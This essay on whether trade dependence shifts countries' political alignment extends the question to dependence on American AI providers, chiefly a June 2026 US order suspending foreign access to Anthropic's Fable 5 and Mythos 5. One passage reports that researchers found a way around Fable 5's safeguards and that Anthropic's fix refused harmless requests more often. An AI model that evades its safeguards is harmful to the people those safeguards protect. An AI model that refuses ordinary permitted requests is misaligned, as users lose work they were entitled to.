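Most of the case studies so far concern countries that quarrelled openly with a large trading partner. Statistical studies can cover thousands of pairs of countries, most of which never had such a quarrel. These studies generally find that when a country grows more dependent on a trading partner, its votes at the United Nations move slightly closer to that partner's, but they show much less about arming and alliances.

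### Measuring alignment

Alliance treaties are the most direct evidence of which side a country is on, but countries rarely sign or leave them. *International Friends and Enemies* (Kleinman, Liu and Redding, 2020) counts four countries formally allied with China in 2010 (Iran, North Korea, Pakistan and Russia) and 49 with the United States. China's alliances change too rarely for researchers to test whether trade explains the changes.

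Researchers therefore often use votes in the UN General Assembly, which nearly every country casts many times a year. They code a no as 1, an abstention as 2 and a yes as 3, and calculate a similarity score for each pair of countries:

S = 1 − 2 × (sum of squared differences between their votes) / (largest possible sum)

Suppose two countries vote on 100 resolutions. They agree on 80, one of them abstains on 12, and they vote in opposite ways on 8. The squared differences add up to 12 × 1 + 8 × 4 = 44, out of a possible 400, so S is 1 − 2 × 44/400 = 0.78. S ranges from −1 to 1. Most countries vote yes on most resolutions, so even countries with little in common get high scores. Another measure, the κ-score, corrects for how often each country votes yes, votes no or abstains.

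Both scores also depend on which resolutions are put to a vote. If two countries disagree only about the Middle East, their similarity falls in a year with more Middle East resolutions, though neither has changed its policy. To address this, Michael Bailey, Anton Strezhnev and Erik Voeten used recurring resolutions to estimate each country's ideal point, its position on a scale that mainly reflects support for the American-led order.

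### Measuring dependence

The simplest measures of dependence are trade with the partner as a share of GDP and the partner's share of all trade, which Hirschman's index of concentration summarises. Neither reflects how badly a country needs the goods. Veetil (2026), in *How Vulnerable is India's Economy to Foreign Sanctions?*, simulated what would happen if each of more than 3,500 foreign industries stopped supplying India. In the simulation, Saudi and Emirati oil and gas were the most dangerous to lose, and nearly all of the twenty most dangerous losses were in fossil fuels, mining or related industries.

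Liu and Yang compare how much two countries depend on imports from each other, and give more weight to goods that are hard to replace. In a simplified version, one country gets 40% of a good from its partner, and the partner gets 10% of the same good from that country. If the trade elasticity is 2, which means buyers find it hard to switch suppliers, the partner's power is (0.40 − 0.10) / 2 = 0.15. If the elasticity is 10, the partner's power is 0.03.

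Kleinman and colleagues estimate how much a country's real income changes when a partner's productivity grows, which they call real income exposure. In about 30% of pairs, income falls. Chile and South Africa, for example, both export raw materials, so growth in one can take customers from the other. Exposure measures a country's stake in its partner's prosperity, which often goes along with vulnerability to a trade cutoff but isn't the same thing.

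### Friendship as a cause of trade

Countries that trade more with each other may vote alike because they were already friendly. Friendly countries may trade more partly because companies avoid places where a political quarrel could ruin them. Joanne Gowa and Edward Mansfield found in 1993 that great powers traded more with their allies, and argued that this made sense because trade strengthens the trading partner's military. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, found that countries that signed regional trade agreements between 1990 and 2015 began to vote more alike, but they may have signed because they were already growing closer.

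Liu and Yang found direct evidence that politics affects trade. They studied changes of government after elections, which can sour relations with another country for reasons unrelated to trade. When relations soured, governments built up their trade power, for example by limiting imports from the other country, according to the Harvard Gazette. Trade and friendship between two such countries would therefore fall together even if trade had no effect on friendship.

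Researchers can reduce this problem by following the same pair of countries over time, which removes the influence of fixed features such as distance and a common language. A stronger method is to use an instrument, which is something that changed trade but had no other connection with politics. Suppose cheaper flights raised trade by 10% more for some pairs than for others, and vote similarity then rose by 0.002 more in the pairs with the larger trade increase. If flights affected votes only through trade, then 10% more trade raised similarity by 0.002.

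### Trade with China and support for its positions

Kreps and Flores-Macías (2013) compared African and Latin American countries' trade with China between 1992 and 2006 to their UN votes on human rights, a subject on which China's own position had stayed constant. A 1% increase in trade went with a 0.02% increase in agreement with China, according to The Journalist's Resource's *Foreign policy and trade*. If that ratio holds for larger changes, doubling trade raises agreement by about 1.4%, enough to move a country from agreeing with China on 70 votes out of 100 to agreeing on 71. A typical increase in the trade's importance to China's partner had a larger effect, raising agreement by 12%.

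Kastner (2016), in *Buying Influence?*, examined countries' positions on issues that matter more to China than most UN votes do. Countries that depended more on trade with China were more likely to recognise it as a market economy, but the evidence that they were more accommodating on Taiwan and Tibet was ambiguous.

Recognition as a market economy protects Chinese exporters from some import duties. Suppose a Chinese company sells steel abroad for $500 a tonne and at home for $480. Compared with its home price, its export price isn't too low. But an importing country that doesn't recognise China as a market economy may instead compare the $500 with the $650 that steel costs in some third country, and impose a 30% duty. A country that gives up the right to do this is making a commercial concession to a trading partner, which is weak evidence of whose side it would take in a crisis.

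The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they measured different kinds of support. Results also depend on which votes researchers examine. African countries that trade more with China have tended to vote more like the United States, except on human rights, the subject Kreps and Flores-Macías chose.

### Evidence from China's growth and cheaper flights

Kleinman and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to separate cause from effect. They first looked at how 119 countries' votes changed between 1980 and 2010, as China grew. Countries whose exposure to China rose by one standard deviation more than the average (a standard deviation is roughly the typical gap between a country and the average) voted 0.26 standard deviations closer to China. Differences in exposure accounted for only about 5% of the variation in how votes changed.

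To rule out that friendship with China had caused the exposure, they used world trade data from 1980 to calculate how doubling China's productivity would have changed each country's exposure. Friendships formed after 1980 can't have affected this prediction. When they used it as the instrument, the estimated effect was more than twice as large.

This method deals well with reverse causation, but a richer China also had more money for loans and aid, and a stronger military. If China used these most in the countries that gained most from its growth, the estimated effect of trade would also include the effects of loans, aid and military power.

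The second instrument was the fall in the cost of air transport. Aircraft take a much shorter route than ships between Germany and Japan, but a similar one between Britain and the United States. Cheaper air freight therefore helped German trade with Japan more than British trade with America. Using data for 1970–2012, Kleinman and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation rise in exposure increased vote similarity by 0.094 standard deviations. Cheap flights also carry students, migrants and officials, who might bring countries together even without trade.

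In the air-transport study, the coefficient of S on the logarithm of trade is 0.0202 with exposure held constant, so doubling trade raises S by an estimated 0.0202 × ln 2, or 0.014. S rises by 0.02 when two countries go from voting in opposite ways to agreeing on one resolution in 100, so doubling trade has the same effect as such a change on about 0.7 resolutions in 100. A one-standard-deviation rise in exposure matches a change on another two to four. The 0.7 figure is uncertain because trade had no clear positive effect in the study of China alone once exposure was held constant.

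The argument behind this work also differs from Hirschman's influence effect. In the model that Kleinman and colleagues use, a government supports its partner politically because the partner's growth will make its own people richer, and neither side makes threats. The results are therefore better evidence that trade changes what governments want than that it makes them fear their partners.

### Trade and alliances

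The political scientist Benjamin Fordham argued in 2010 that great powers have a reason to protect smaller countries they trade with, because a war would interrupt the trade. He found that trade made alliances between them more likely. Kleinman and colleagues also found, in their air-transport study, that a one-standard-deviation rise in exposure made a defence pact between two countries about 2 to 3 percentage points more likely.

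The size of that effect is doubtful, though its direction is more believable. The same method implies that the rise in exposure makes two countries about 3 to 4 percentage points less likely to be strategic rivals (countries whose leaders see each other as threats or enemies). But well under 1% of pairs were rivals in a typical year, so for most pairs the probability could not have fallen that far.

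These studies also test whether countries ally with their trading partners, but a study of balancing needs to test whether trade stops them from allying with a partner's rivals. Turkey depended heavily on trade with Germany in 1939 but allied with Britain and France. A study of country pairs would count the treaty as an alliance between Turkey and two countries with which it traded little, and the data for those pairs wouldn't show that Turkey had defied its main customer. A better test would be whether a country's dependence on a dominant power predicts fewer treaties, arms purchases or joint exercises with that power's opponents.

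Liu and Yang's study bears more directly on how a dominant power uses trade. They followed pairs of countries over about twenty years and found that when one country gained trade power over another, the two governments negotiated and dealt with each other more. To separate cause from effect, they used an instrument based on countries' exposure to trade in particular industries. One would expect more negotiation if the stronger side had begun to make demands, but the increase doesn't show that the weaker side gave way.

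### What 3,160 simulated cutoffs show

Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026), in *Economic Power in International Trade*, calculated how much each side would lose if two countries stopped trading. They used a table of who bought what from whom in 2022, covering 80 economies with 50 industries each, and simulated a cutoff for each of the 3,160 pairs of economies.

Suppose two countries trade $10 billion of goods and services a year. The simulated cutoff blocks $9 billion of this, since no embargo is perfect. Buyers and sellers then replace 70% of the blocked trade, or $6.3 billion, through existing partners, leaving a loss of $2.7 billion. A factory short of one input can't make full use of its others, so it produces less, and its customers run short in turn. The calculation continues until these effects settle.

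The losses below are percentages of each country's gross economic activity, which is larger than GDP because it counts a car and its parts separately.

| Weaker side | Its loss | Stronger side | Its loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 11.5 | China | 0.4 |
| Mexico | 10.9 | United States | 0.6 |
| Canada | 9.3 | United States | 1.0 |
| Taiwan | 7.4 | China | 0.6 |
| South Korea | 5.6 | China | 0.9 |
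| Australia | 3.3 | China | 0.8 |
| Japan | 2.6 | China | 0.9 |
| China | 1.4 | United States | 0.6 |

In the median pair, the share of economic activity that the weaker side loses is 4.4 times the share that the stronger side loses. Only one pair in seven is close to balanced. The United States is the stronger side against all 79 other countries, and China is the stronger side against all but the United States.

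Most of this follows from the relative size of the two economies. If a trade cutoff costs a $200 billion economy $8 billion and a $1,000 billion economy $10 billion, the smaller one loses 4% and the larger 1%. The ratio of the percentage losses, 4, is the size ratio (larger to smaller, 5) multiplied by the ratio of dollar losses (smaller to larger, 0.8), and the same formula holds for any pair. In the median pair, one economy is about five times as large as the other, but their dollar losses differ by a factor of only about 1.3. The larger economy is the stronger side in 94% of pairs.

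What two countries trade matters more when their economies are similar in size. South Korea's economy is a third larger than Australia's, but Korea would lose 1.2% of its economic activity and Australia 0.8%. Korea mostly buys fuel and ores from Australia. It loses $4.60 of activity for each dollar of these that it can't replace, while Australia loses $1.70 for each dollar of lost sales. In 23% of pairs where the larger economy is no more than twice the size of the smaller, the smaller economy is the stronger side.

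The trade balance explains almost nothing about which of two trading partners is more powerful. The country with the surplus is the stronger side in only 54% of pairs, and adding the balance to a statistical model typically improves its explanation of power by a thousandth. Losing a dollar of imported inputs usually reduces a country's economic activity more than losing a dollar of exports does ($2.70 against $1.60 in the median case), but losing imported consumer goods doesn't idle factories. Imports are typically a mixture of the two, about 61% inputs, so losing a dollar of imports reduces activity about as much as losing a dollar of exports.

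Cambodia sells China little, yet its government is close to China. Bhattathiripad and Veetil's estimates help explain why. They estimate that a trade cutoff would reduce Cambodia's economic activity by 7.6%, more than Singapore's (5.8%), Malaysia's (5.7%) or Indonesia's (2.8%). But Vietnam, which would lose the most of the five, has been fortifying islands that China claims.

### What the simulations leave out

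Bhattathiripad and Veetil assume that prices stay fixed and that workers and capital can't move to other industries. In a real cutoff, higher prices encourage buyers to use less and other suppliers to sell more, as they did when Germany lost Russian gas. The simulations also don't allow new trade between industries that didn't already deal with each other. The estimated losses therefore fit the first months of a cutoff better than its third year, when a country may have built a new terminal or found new customers.

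The size of the losses also depends heavily on the assumption that 30% of the blocked trade finds no replacement. If only 15% found no replacement, losses would fall by roughly half, to about 6% for Vietnam. The comparison between the two sides is much more reliable because changing such assumptions affects both similarly. In at least 99% of pairs, the same side remained the stronger one across the settings tested, and letting prices adjust changed the ranking of countries only slightly.

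Fifty industries are also too few to capture some important dependence. Rare earths are counted within a much larger mining or metals industry, though a carmaker may have to stop production without the magnets made from them. The simulations also cut all trade between two countries at once, while governments choose to restrict goods that hurt the other side more than themselves, as China did when it spared Australian iron ore. A country that would lose from a complete break may therefore still be able to make a strong threat.

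### The historical record of sanctions

Bhattathiripad and Veetil tested their measure on 45 decisions to restrict trade between 1998 and 2022, using trade data from the time of each decision. They expected governments to start such disputes mostly when they were the stronger side.

| | Cases | Sender was the stronger side |
|---|---|---|
| New restrictions | 36 | 32 |
| Retaliation | 9 | 3 |
| Episodes in the Global Sanctions Data Base | 185 | 170 |
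| The same, without the United States and China as senders | 109 | 94 |

They calculate that 36 coin tosses would produce 32 or more heads about once in a million tries. Chance is too easy a comparison, because large economies impose many of the world's sanctions and are the stronger side in nearly all their relationships. Simply predicting that the larger economy acts first would probably be almost as accurate. The last row is more persuasive because it excludes the two countries that were almost certain to pass the test, and the sender was still stronger 86% of the time.

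The exceptions bear on balancing because they suggest that, when territory is at stake, a government may break off trade even if doing so will hurt its own country more. India restricted trade with China in 2020 after a deadly border clash, and Pakistan stopped trade with India in 2019 after India ended Kashmir's autonomy. Both contests were nearly even, but in each the country that restricted trade had more to lose. Weaker states also retaliated against stronger ones, as Ukraine did against Russia in 2016.

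### What votes can't show about arming or fighting

Most General Assembly resolutions are not binding, so a government risks little by casting a friendly vote. India and Pakistan have fought several wars and plan for another, but they often vote alike because both take the side of developing countries on many issues. Judged by their votes alone, they would appear to have a fairly close relationship.

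A government might vote with a dominant power to make its own rearmament look less hostile. After the Note Crisis of 1961, for example, Finland accommodated the Soviet Union in its diplomacy while buying new weapons. A study of its diplomacy alone would have missed those purchases.

Votes also don't measure how trade affects the risk of war. Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2025), in *The Fragmentation Paradox*, argue that a country that reduces its dependence on a rival may need to make fewer concessions to keep the peace. But with less trade to lose, both countries also have less reason to hold back in a crisis. The country that reduced its dependence could become freer to balance and more likely to end up in a war.

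## Dependence on American AI providers and the June 2026 suspension of foreign access

The latest trade table in these studies covers 2022, when few companies or governments relied on AI models. Many now do. Three American developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make most of the frontier models, the most capable at a given time. Customers abroad normally use these models over the internet and don't have their own copies. In June 2026 the US government barred all foreigners from using two of them, which showed how dependence on AI differs from dependence on coal, gas or a large export market.

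### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Anyone could use Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it through Project Glasswing only to a small group of organisations that would use it to find and fix weaknesses in software.

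At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department barring every foreign national from both models, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

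The letter didn't explain the security concern in any detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Officials had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers described a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had an interest in playing this down, but when it tested the findings, several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws.

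Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets it require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The department had never used these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner.

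Treating remote access as an export was also new. Someone in Toronto who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer, but the model stays in the data centre. The department had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The government lifted the controls about a week later, for other reasons.

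### How access returned

| 2026 | What the US government did | Who could use the models |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Nobody, because Anthropic shut both off |
| 26 June | Exempted certain "trusted partners", for Mythos 5 only | Selected American organisations and their foreign employees |
| 30 June | Lifted the controls on both models | Everyone for Fable 5, from 1 July |
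| Late September | Asked developers not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute before release | American testers first |
| October | Withdrew that request | British testers again |

The 26 June exemption also let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. All the outside organisations that regained access then were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The European Union had spent weeks negotiating for access to Mythos, received an offer in early June and lost it within days.

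Anthropic got the controls lifted by negotiating. It trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though the filter also refused harmless requests more often. It promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models, promptly report serious safeguard failures, and provide staff and computing capacity for joint research. The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again, as Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) points out.

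Foreign governments asked to regain access. At a G7 summit in France that began three days after the order, leaders talked to Lutnick about giving access to advanced American models to "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. Later that month Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, went to Washington to sign Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains. *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears* (Reiners, 2026) reports that his main request was a guarantee of future access to American chips and models, which he did not get.

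Such a guarantee would be hard to make credible. Chavez (2026) notes in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* that a company can promise to fight an order in court but must obey it in the end. A president's promise not to give such an order wouldn't bind the next president, who would still have the legal power to give it. American officials have called their promise of chips to the United Arab Emirates "ironclad", but it isn't a law. Breaking a public promise would still damage the government's reputation, so the promise is worth something.

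### Washington's control over new models

The government had set up a voluntary system on 2 June, ten days before the order, under which developers could show it powerful models up to 30 days before release. The executive order creating the system said it did not authorise mandatory licensing, but after the Anthropic episode, companies had reason to doubt that they could refuse. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request, and it got approval for a broad launch on 8 July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing without a law behind it.

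*The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for the lists of partners who could use their most sensitive models. The White House said participation was voluntary, but two people familiar with the matter told CNBC otherwise. The government finalised its testing framework in August without publishing it. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), it was still unclear in mid-October whether the framework barred companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

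Britain's AI Security Institute tests new models for dangerous abilities, often before release. Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) reports that in late September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American officials review new models first, "because they're American companies". The companies didn't object, and Anthropic limited the institute's access to Mythos 5.1, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). A request to two companies was enough to deprive British officials of a way to judge the risks of models their country would soon be using. By 11 October the US government had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

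### A lever over allies or an improvised measure

Coercion normally has a target and a demand. When China blocked Lithuanian goods, Lithuania knew why and roughly what would end the dispute. The June order, by contrast, applied to every country at once and also cut off American customers, and Washington asked foreign governments for nothing in return for lifting it. Reiners calls the order a kneejerk reaction with the only tool the administration had, and the German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* describes a "snap decision" made after Amazon's chief executive alerted senior officials.

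The order also damaged the administration's plan to get the world to use American AI. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, compares the order to Edward Snowden's disclosures of American surveillance in 2013, when Kerry was acting commerce secretary. Those disclosures led foreign customers to look for alternatives to American technology, and European courts later struck down two agreements on transferring data to the United States.

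The US government has cut off particular foreigners more deliberately. In a case with a clear political purpose, it sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, over the court's arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. Khan then reportedly lost access to his email, which Microsoft hosted. Microsoft told the British Parliament that the court had decided to disconnect him, but corrected that statement after reports that it had warned the court to cut him off or lose the service entirely.

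Those who see the June order as a source of leverage point mainly to what came next. Within days, Lutnick was discussing privileged access for trusted partners. CEPA, a Washington think tank, warned that such a scheme would let the United States grant or remove access at will, with allies competing for a place on the list. No public evidence shows that an ally has given up a policy to get on the list. The EU joined Pax Silica while it was seeking access to Mythos, but France had dropped its objections after receiving informal assurances about chip controls, so the loss of access may have had little to do with the EU's decision.

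The evidence suggests that the American government improvised the suspension. But it may still have gained influence unintentionally, because every government that relies on American models now knows it could lose access. A future cutoff could also be more selective. HSF Kramer notes that during the suspension Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on users' citizenship. If companies can tell foreign users from American ones, the government could bar a single country without cutting off its own citizens, and the threat would be more credible because carrying it out would cause less disruption at home.

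### Speed, stockpiles and substitutes

The table compares AI with the Russian gas that Europe lost in 2022. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can run it without permission.

| | Pipeline gas | Hosted AI model | Open-weight model on the user's own computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast the supplier can stop it | Hours | Minutes or hours | It can't, once the user has a copy |
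| Whether the user can store it | Yes, for part of a winter | No | Yes, though newer models overtake it |
| What can replace it | Shipped gas, other pipelines and lower use, over months | Another model, often within days | – |
| What the supplier learns about the user's plans | Little | Possibly a lot | Nothing |

A supplier can cut off gas almost as quickly as access to an AI model, but customers can store gas in advance. Germany already had enough in storage to get through much of the winter when Russia stopped Nord Stream 1. Users of Fable 5 can't store a year's worth of answers, because they don't yet know all the questions they will ask. American companies sell some protection against a sudden cutoff. Google offers a cloud that can run without an internet connection, and Microsoft keeps a copy of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if it has to end service. Without American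 updates, however, these systems would gradually go out of date.

The harm from losing access depends on what users can switch to, as in Hirschman's account of trade. Suppose a company's engineers produce work worth $10 million a year with the newest American model, $9.5 million with an older one, $9.2 million with the best open-weight model and $8 million without AI.

| What the US government withdraws | What the company uses instead | Yearly loss |
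|---|---|---|
| One provider's newest model | An older American model | $0.5 million |
| All American models | An open-weight model | $0.8 million |
| All American models, when no open-weight model exists | No AI | $2 million |

In this example, open-weight models reduce the worst possible loss by 60%. The June order was of the mildest kind, since foreigners could still use OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's older models. It is therefore weak evidence of how much harm a ban on all American models would do.

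The best open-weight models are Chinese and still some months behind the American frontier. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind put China about six months behind in January. On that estimate, a country that lost all American models would be left with models about as good as those it had six months earlier, which would be an inconvenience for most office work and programming.

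The gap in ability between two models can grow even if the lag between them stays the same in months. If the length of the tasks that the best models can finish doubles every year, a model six months behind can handle tasks about 70% as long. If the length doubles every four months, it can handle tasks only about 35% as long. At that faster rate, a six-month lag would matter a great deal in a contest between hackers and defenders, though perhaps not in translating documents.

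A country that relies on Chinese open-weight models needs Chinese developers to keep publishing new ones. If they stopped while American models kept improving at the same pace, the six-month lag would grow to eighteen months after a year. Still, no government can remotely withdraw a copy someone has already saved.

Open-weight models also need computers to run on. Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold about 70% of the European cloud market, according to the Centre for European Reform. A French company that runs a Chinese model on an American cloud could lose access to that cloud. If the company bought its own chips, they would keep working, but American companies design most of the best ones and the US government controls their export. *Bolted to the Floor, Not Written in the Clouds*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, therefore recommends building more computing capacity in Europe,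 which would make "good enough" AI less dependent on foreign providers.

Switching AI models can be much harder for an institution than for one person. A programmer may only need to edit a few lines of code, but a bank that uses a model to check loan applications has to test the replacement, rewrite its instructions and perhaps satisfy a regulator. The June suspension was an easy case because Fable 5 had been out for only three days and few institutions could have built much around it. A cutoff after two years of use would be more expensive, especially for an organisation that had dismissed the people who used to do the work.

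### What a provider can see and influence

Buying coal reveals how much of it a state needs, but an official who asks a hosted model to compare plans for moving troops reveals the plans to its provider. Anthropic requires Fable 5 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it can detect misuse. This may be good security practice, but it also leaves a record of the work outside the customer's control.

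American law gives the government several ways to obtain such records. Under the CLOUD Act, it can make a company hand over data that the company controls abroad. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, it can secretly require help with surveillance of foreigners. Chavez calls this power the "long arm" and distinguishes it from the "kill switch," the power to cut off service. Providers contest some demands, and customers who hold their own encryption keys can protect stored files. But a hosted model normally needs a question in unencrypted form to answer it, and methods for keeping data secret during that step are still incomplete.

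This makes hosted AI a poor tool for planning to balance against the United States. Suppose six governments wanted to negotiate a defence pact without Washington knowing. If officials from even one drafted its position with a hosted American model, the United States might learn of the pact early enough to pressure the others. The governments could avoid this risk by using an open-weight model on an isolated network, or no AI at all. The danger is greatest if officials don't think of everyday writing and research as sensitive.

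A provider also influences the advice its model gives. *Artificial Intelligence as Cognitive Infrastructure* argues that European law governs how people use AI but doesn't reach the foreign developers who decide what a model optimises for and when it changes. A small bias could matter if many officials relied on the same model. For example, the model might describe American weapons slightly more favourably than French ones in thousands of reports, without any single report looking wrong.

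Unlike trade, biased advice from AI models could change what officials believe even if no exporters or other domestic group profited. But there is no public evidence that the US government has ordered a developer to slant advice to foreigners, and surveillance is the better-documented danger. Governments can check for slanted advice by putting the same questions to models from several countries.

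### Defence, cyber security and research

Imported AI can strengthen a state's armed forces through Hirschman's supply effect, and a dominant power that controls the AI can take that strength away. Cyber security is the clearest current example. Before the order, organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care, were using Mythos to look for weaknesses in their systems. American officials now decide which NATO allies get such models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*). According to Chatham House, Anthropic engineers reportedly help the US National Security Agency use Mythos in operations against adversaries. In a dispute with an ally, the United States could keep such a model for attack while denying the ally its use for defence.

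Some of the benefit would survive a cutoff. A water company that has fixed a flaw in its software stays protected from attacks on that flaw, so a government can still benefit from access it later loses. The protection weakens as companies install new software, which brings new flaws.

AI may also help a dominant power extend its lead, because developers use their models to build better ones. Suppose AI doubles the speed of research in the leading country and raises it by half in a follower. In two years, the leader does what would have taken four years at the old speed, and the follower does what would have taken three. If a cutoff left the follower with no AI, it would do only two years' worth, and the leader would pull ahead twice as fast. Losing AI could therefore slow the work needed to replace it, whereas losing gas for one winter doesn't usually make gas harder to obtain the next.

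Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites an estimate that American private investment in AI was nearly $286 billion in 2025, more than 23 times China's reported total, though the Chinese figure leaves out much state funding. Five American companies expected to spend over $700 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2026.

A bigger budget doesn't ensure a growing lead. Followers can learn from published research and use open-weight models, and they don't have to repeat the leader's failed experiments. Leaders may also slow down deliberately. At the end of November, Anthropic delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to work on security (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). If competitors keep going, a delay that long would use up about a quarter of a six-month lead.

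### What the United States needs from others

AI developers need foreign customers because they spend heavily on a model before selling access to it. Suppose a developer earns $60 billion a year at home and $40 billion abroad, spends 40% of its revenue on running its models and has $50 billion in fixed costs. It makes $10 billion in profit, but without foreign sales it would lose $14 billion. It couldn't save much by producing less, because it would already have trained the models and built the data centres.

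This gives developers a strong reason to oppose cutoffs, but the government makes the decision. In June it imposed the cost on Anthropic anyway, while the two were already in court over the military's use of AI. The government has sometimes given more weight to sales. In 2025 it relaxed controls on sales of Nvidia's chips to China, partly because it feared Chinese buyers would turn to Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese competitor.

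Competition among American developers lets customers use several suppliers, which makes them less exposed to a single company's decisions. SpaceX, for example, acted without any order from Washington when it limited how Ukraine could use its Starlink satellite service. But all the American developers have to obey the same export controls, so a country can protect itself from the US government only by adding suppliers outside American control.

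American AI companies also need products made in other countries. The Netherlands supplies the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on chips, and South Korea supplies much of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Japan provides essential materials and equipment. If these countries acted together, they could seriously damage American plans for new data centres.

But they could not do it in 90 minutes. Existing data centres would keep running, and chip factories could keep using the lithography machines they already had, at least until they needed parts or servicing. A memory embargo would work faster, because every new AI chip needs new memory. If the United States planned to double its computing capacity in a year and an embargo stopped all the growth, it would end the year with half the capacity it had planned, but no less than it started with. Its allies, by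 contrast, could lose access to hosted models on the first day of a suspension.

An embargo would also hurt the countries that imposed it, and some foreign chip equipment is subject to American rules because it contains American technology. Brookings advises middle powers not to use their position to apply pressure, since this would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. Their position is more useful as a deterrent, because an American president who considered cutting off South Korea would have to consider the effect on the supply of memory chips.

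### Whether reliant states could still balance

The comparison suggests an argument that dependence on AI could do what dependence on trade has mostly failed to do, and make balancing impossible:

1. A state that wants to resist a dominant power will need frontier AI for its armed forces, its cyber defences and its research.
2. It can get frontier AI only from companies that obey the dominant power.
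3. The dominant power can notice its preparations and cut it off before it finds a replacement.
4. The dominant power's lead will keep growing, until even all the other states together can't match it.

If all four were true, reliant states would have to act early or lose the chance. Brookings makes a milder case, warning that middle powers could keep formal sovereignty but lose practical control over systems central to their defence and industry. *Europe 2031*, a fictional scenario published in June, depicts a Europe that becomes irrelevant because it fails to compete in frontier AI. Hendrix (2026) notes in *The AI Sovereignty Problem, from Brussels to Bengaluru* that the scenario had placed a cutoff like Anthropic's in 2029.

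As of 2026, states don't yet need frontier AI to balance against a dominant power. They can still buy missiles, train soldiers, fortify islands and sign treaties without it, and those with nuclear weapons can still deter an invasion. The need is more pressing in cyber defence, where attackers with a better model may find flaws that defenders miss. States could plausibly come to need frontier AI more generally if it becomes much better than people at designing weapons or directing large numbers of drones.

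Open-weight models give states an alternative to frontier AI from companies that obey government orders, as long as a model some months behind is good enough. This alternative would no longer work if Chinese developers stopped publishing models, if being months behind came to mean a much larger gap in ability, or if reliant states had no computers of their own. A state that wants to keep the option of balancing can prepare for the last of these by buying chips and saving copies of the best available models in advance.

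A government that prepares on American systems risks early detection and a sudden cutoff, but it can keep sensitive work off them and arrange replacements before it does anything provocative. Losing German weapons in 1939 didn't stop Turkey from allying with Britain and France. A visible cutoff also encourages other states to prepare. Kerry counts about 46 countries that are putting public money into their own AI projects.

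The most important claim, if true, is that one country could outgrow all the others. Suppose again that a dominant power has a strength of 10 and its three neighbours have a combined strength of 12. If AI doubles the dominant power's strength but raises theirs by only a quarter, it will have 20 to their 15, and even an alliance of all three would be too weak to balance against it.

Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought argued in 2025 that a country leading in advanced AI might outgrow the rest of the world without conquering anyone. The argument depends on economic growth that keeps accelerating because AI can do people's work and an economy can produce more AI. A one-year head start makes the leader's output about 4% larger if two otherwise equal economies double every 20 years, but twice as large if they double every year.

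No economy has ever grown nearly that fast. Even with unlimited AI labour, a country would need to build factories, power stations and mines, and import some materials and machines. Other states would probably see the change coming and could restrict those supplies, demand a share of the gains or arm while they were still strong enough. But each might leave the confrontation to the others. This is the most speculative of the four claims and the hardest to answer, because past cases offer little guidance on an economy that doubles in a year.

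Similar reasoning applies to firms. Anthropic depended on the government's permission to sell its best models, and in June it accommodated the government by promising early access and joint research. At the same time, it was suing the government over the Defense Department's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. A dependent firm can therefore resist in one dispute and give way in another. Anthropic would have found resistance harder without independent American courts, and a foreign customer with no rights in those courts has less protection.

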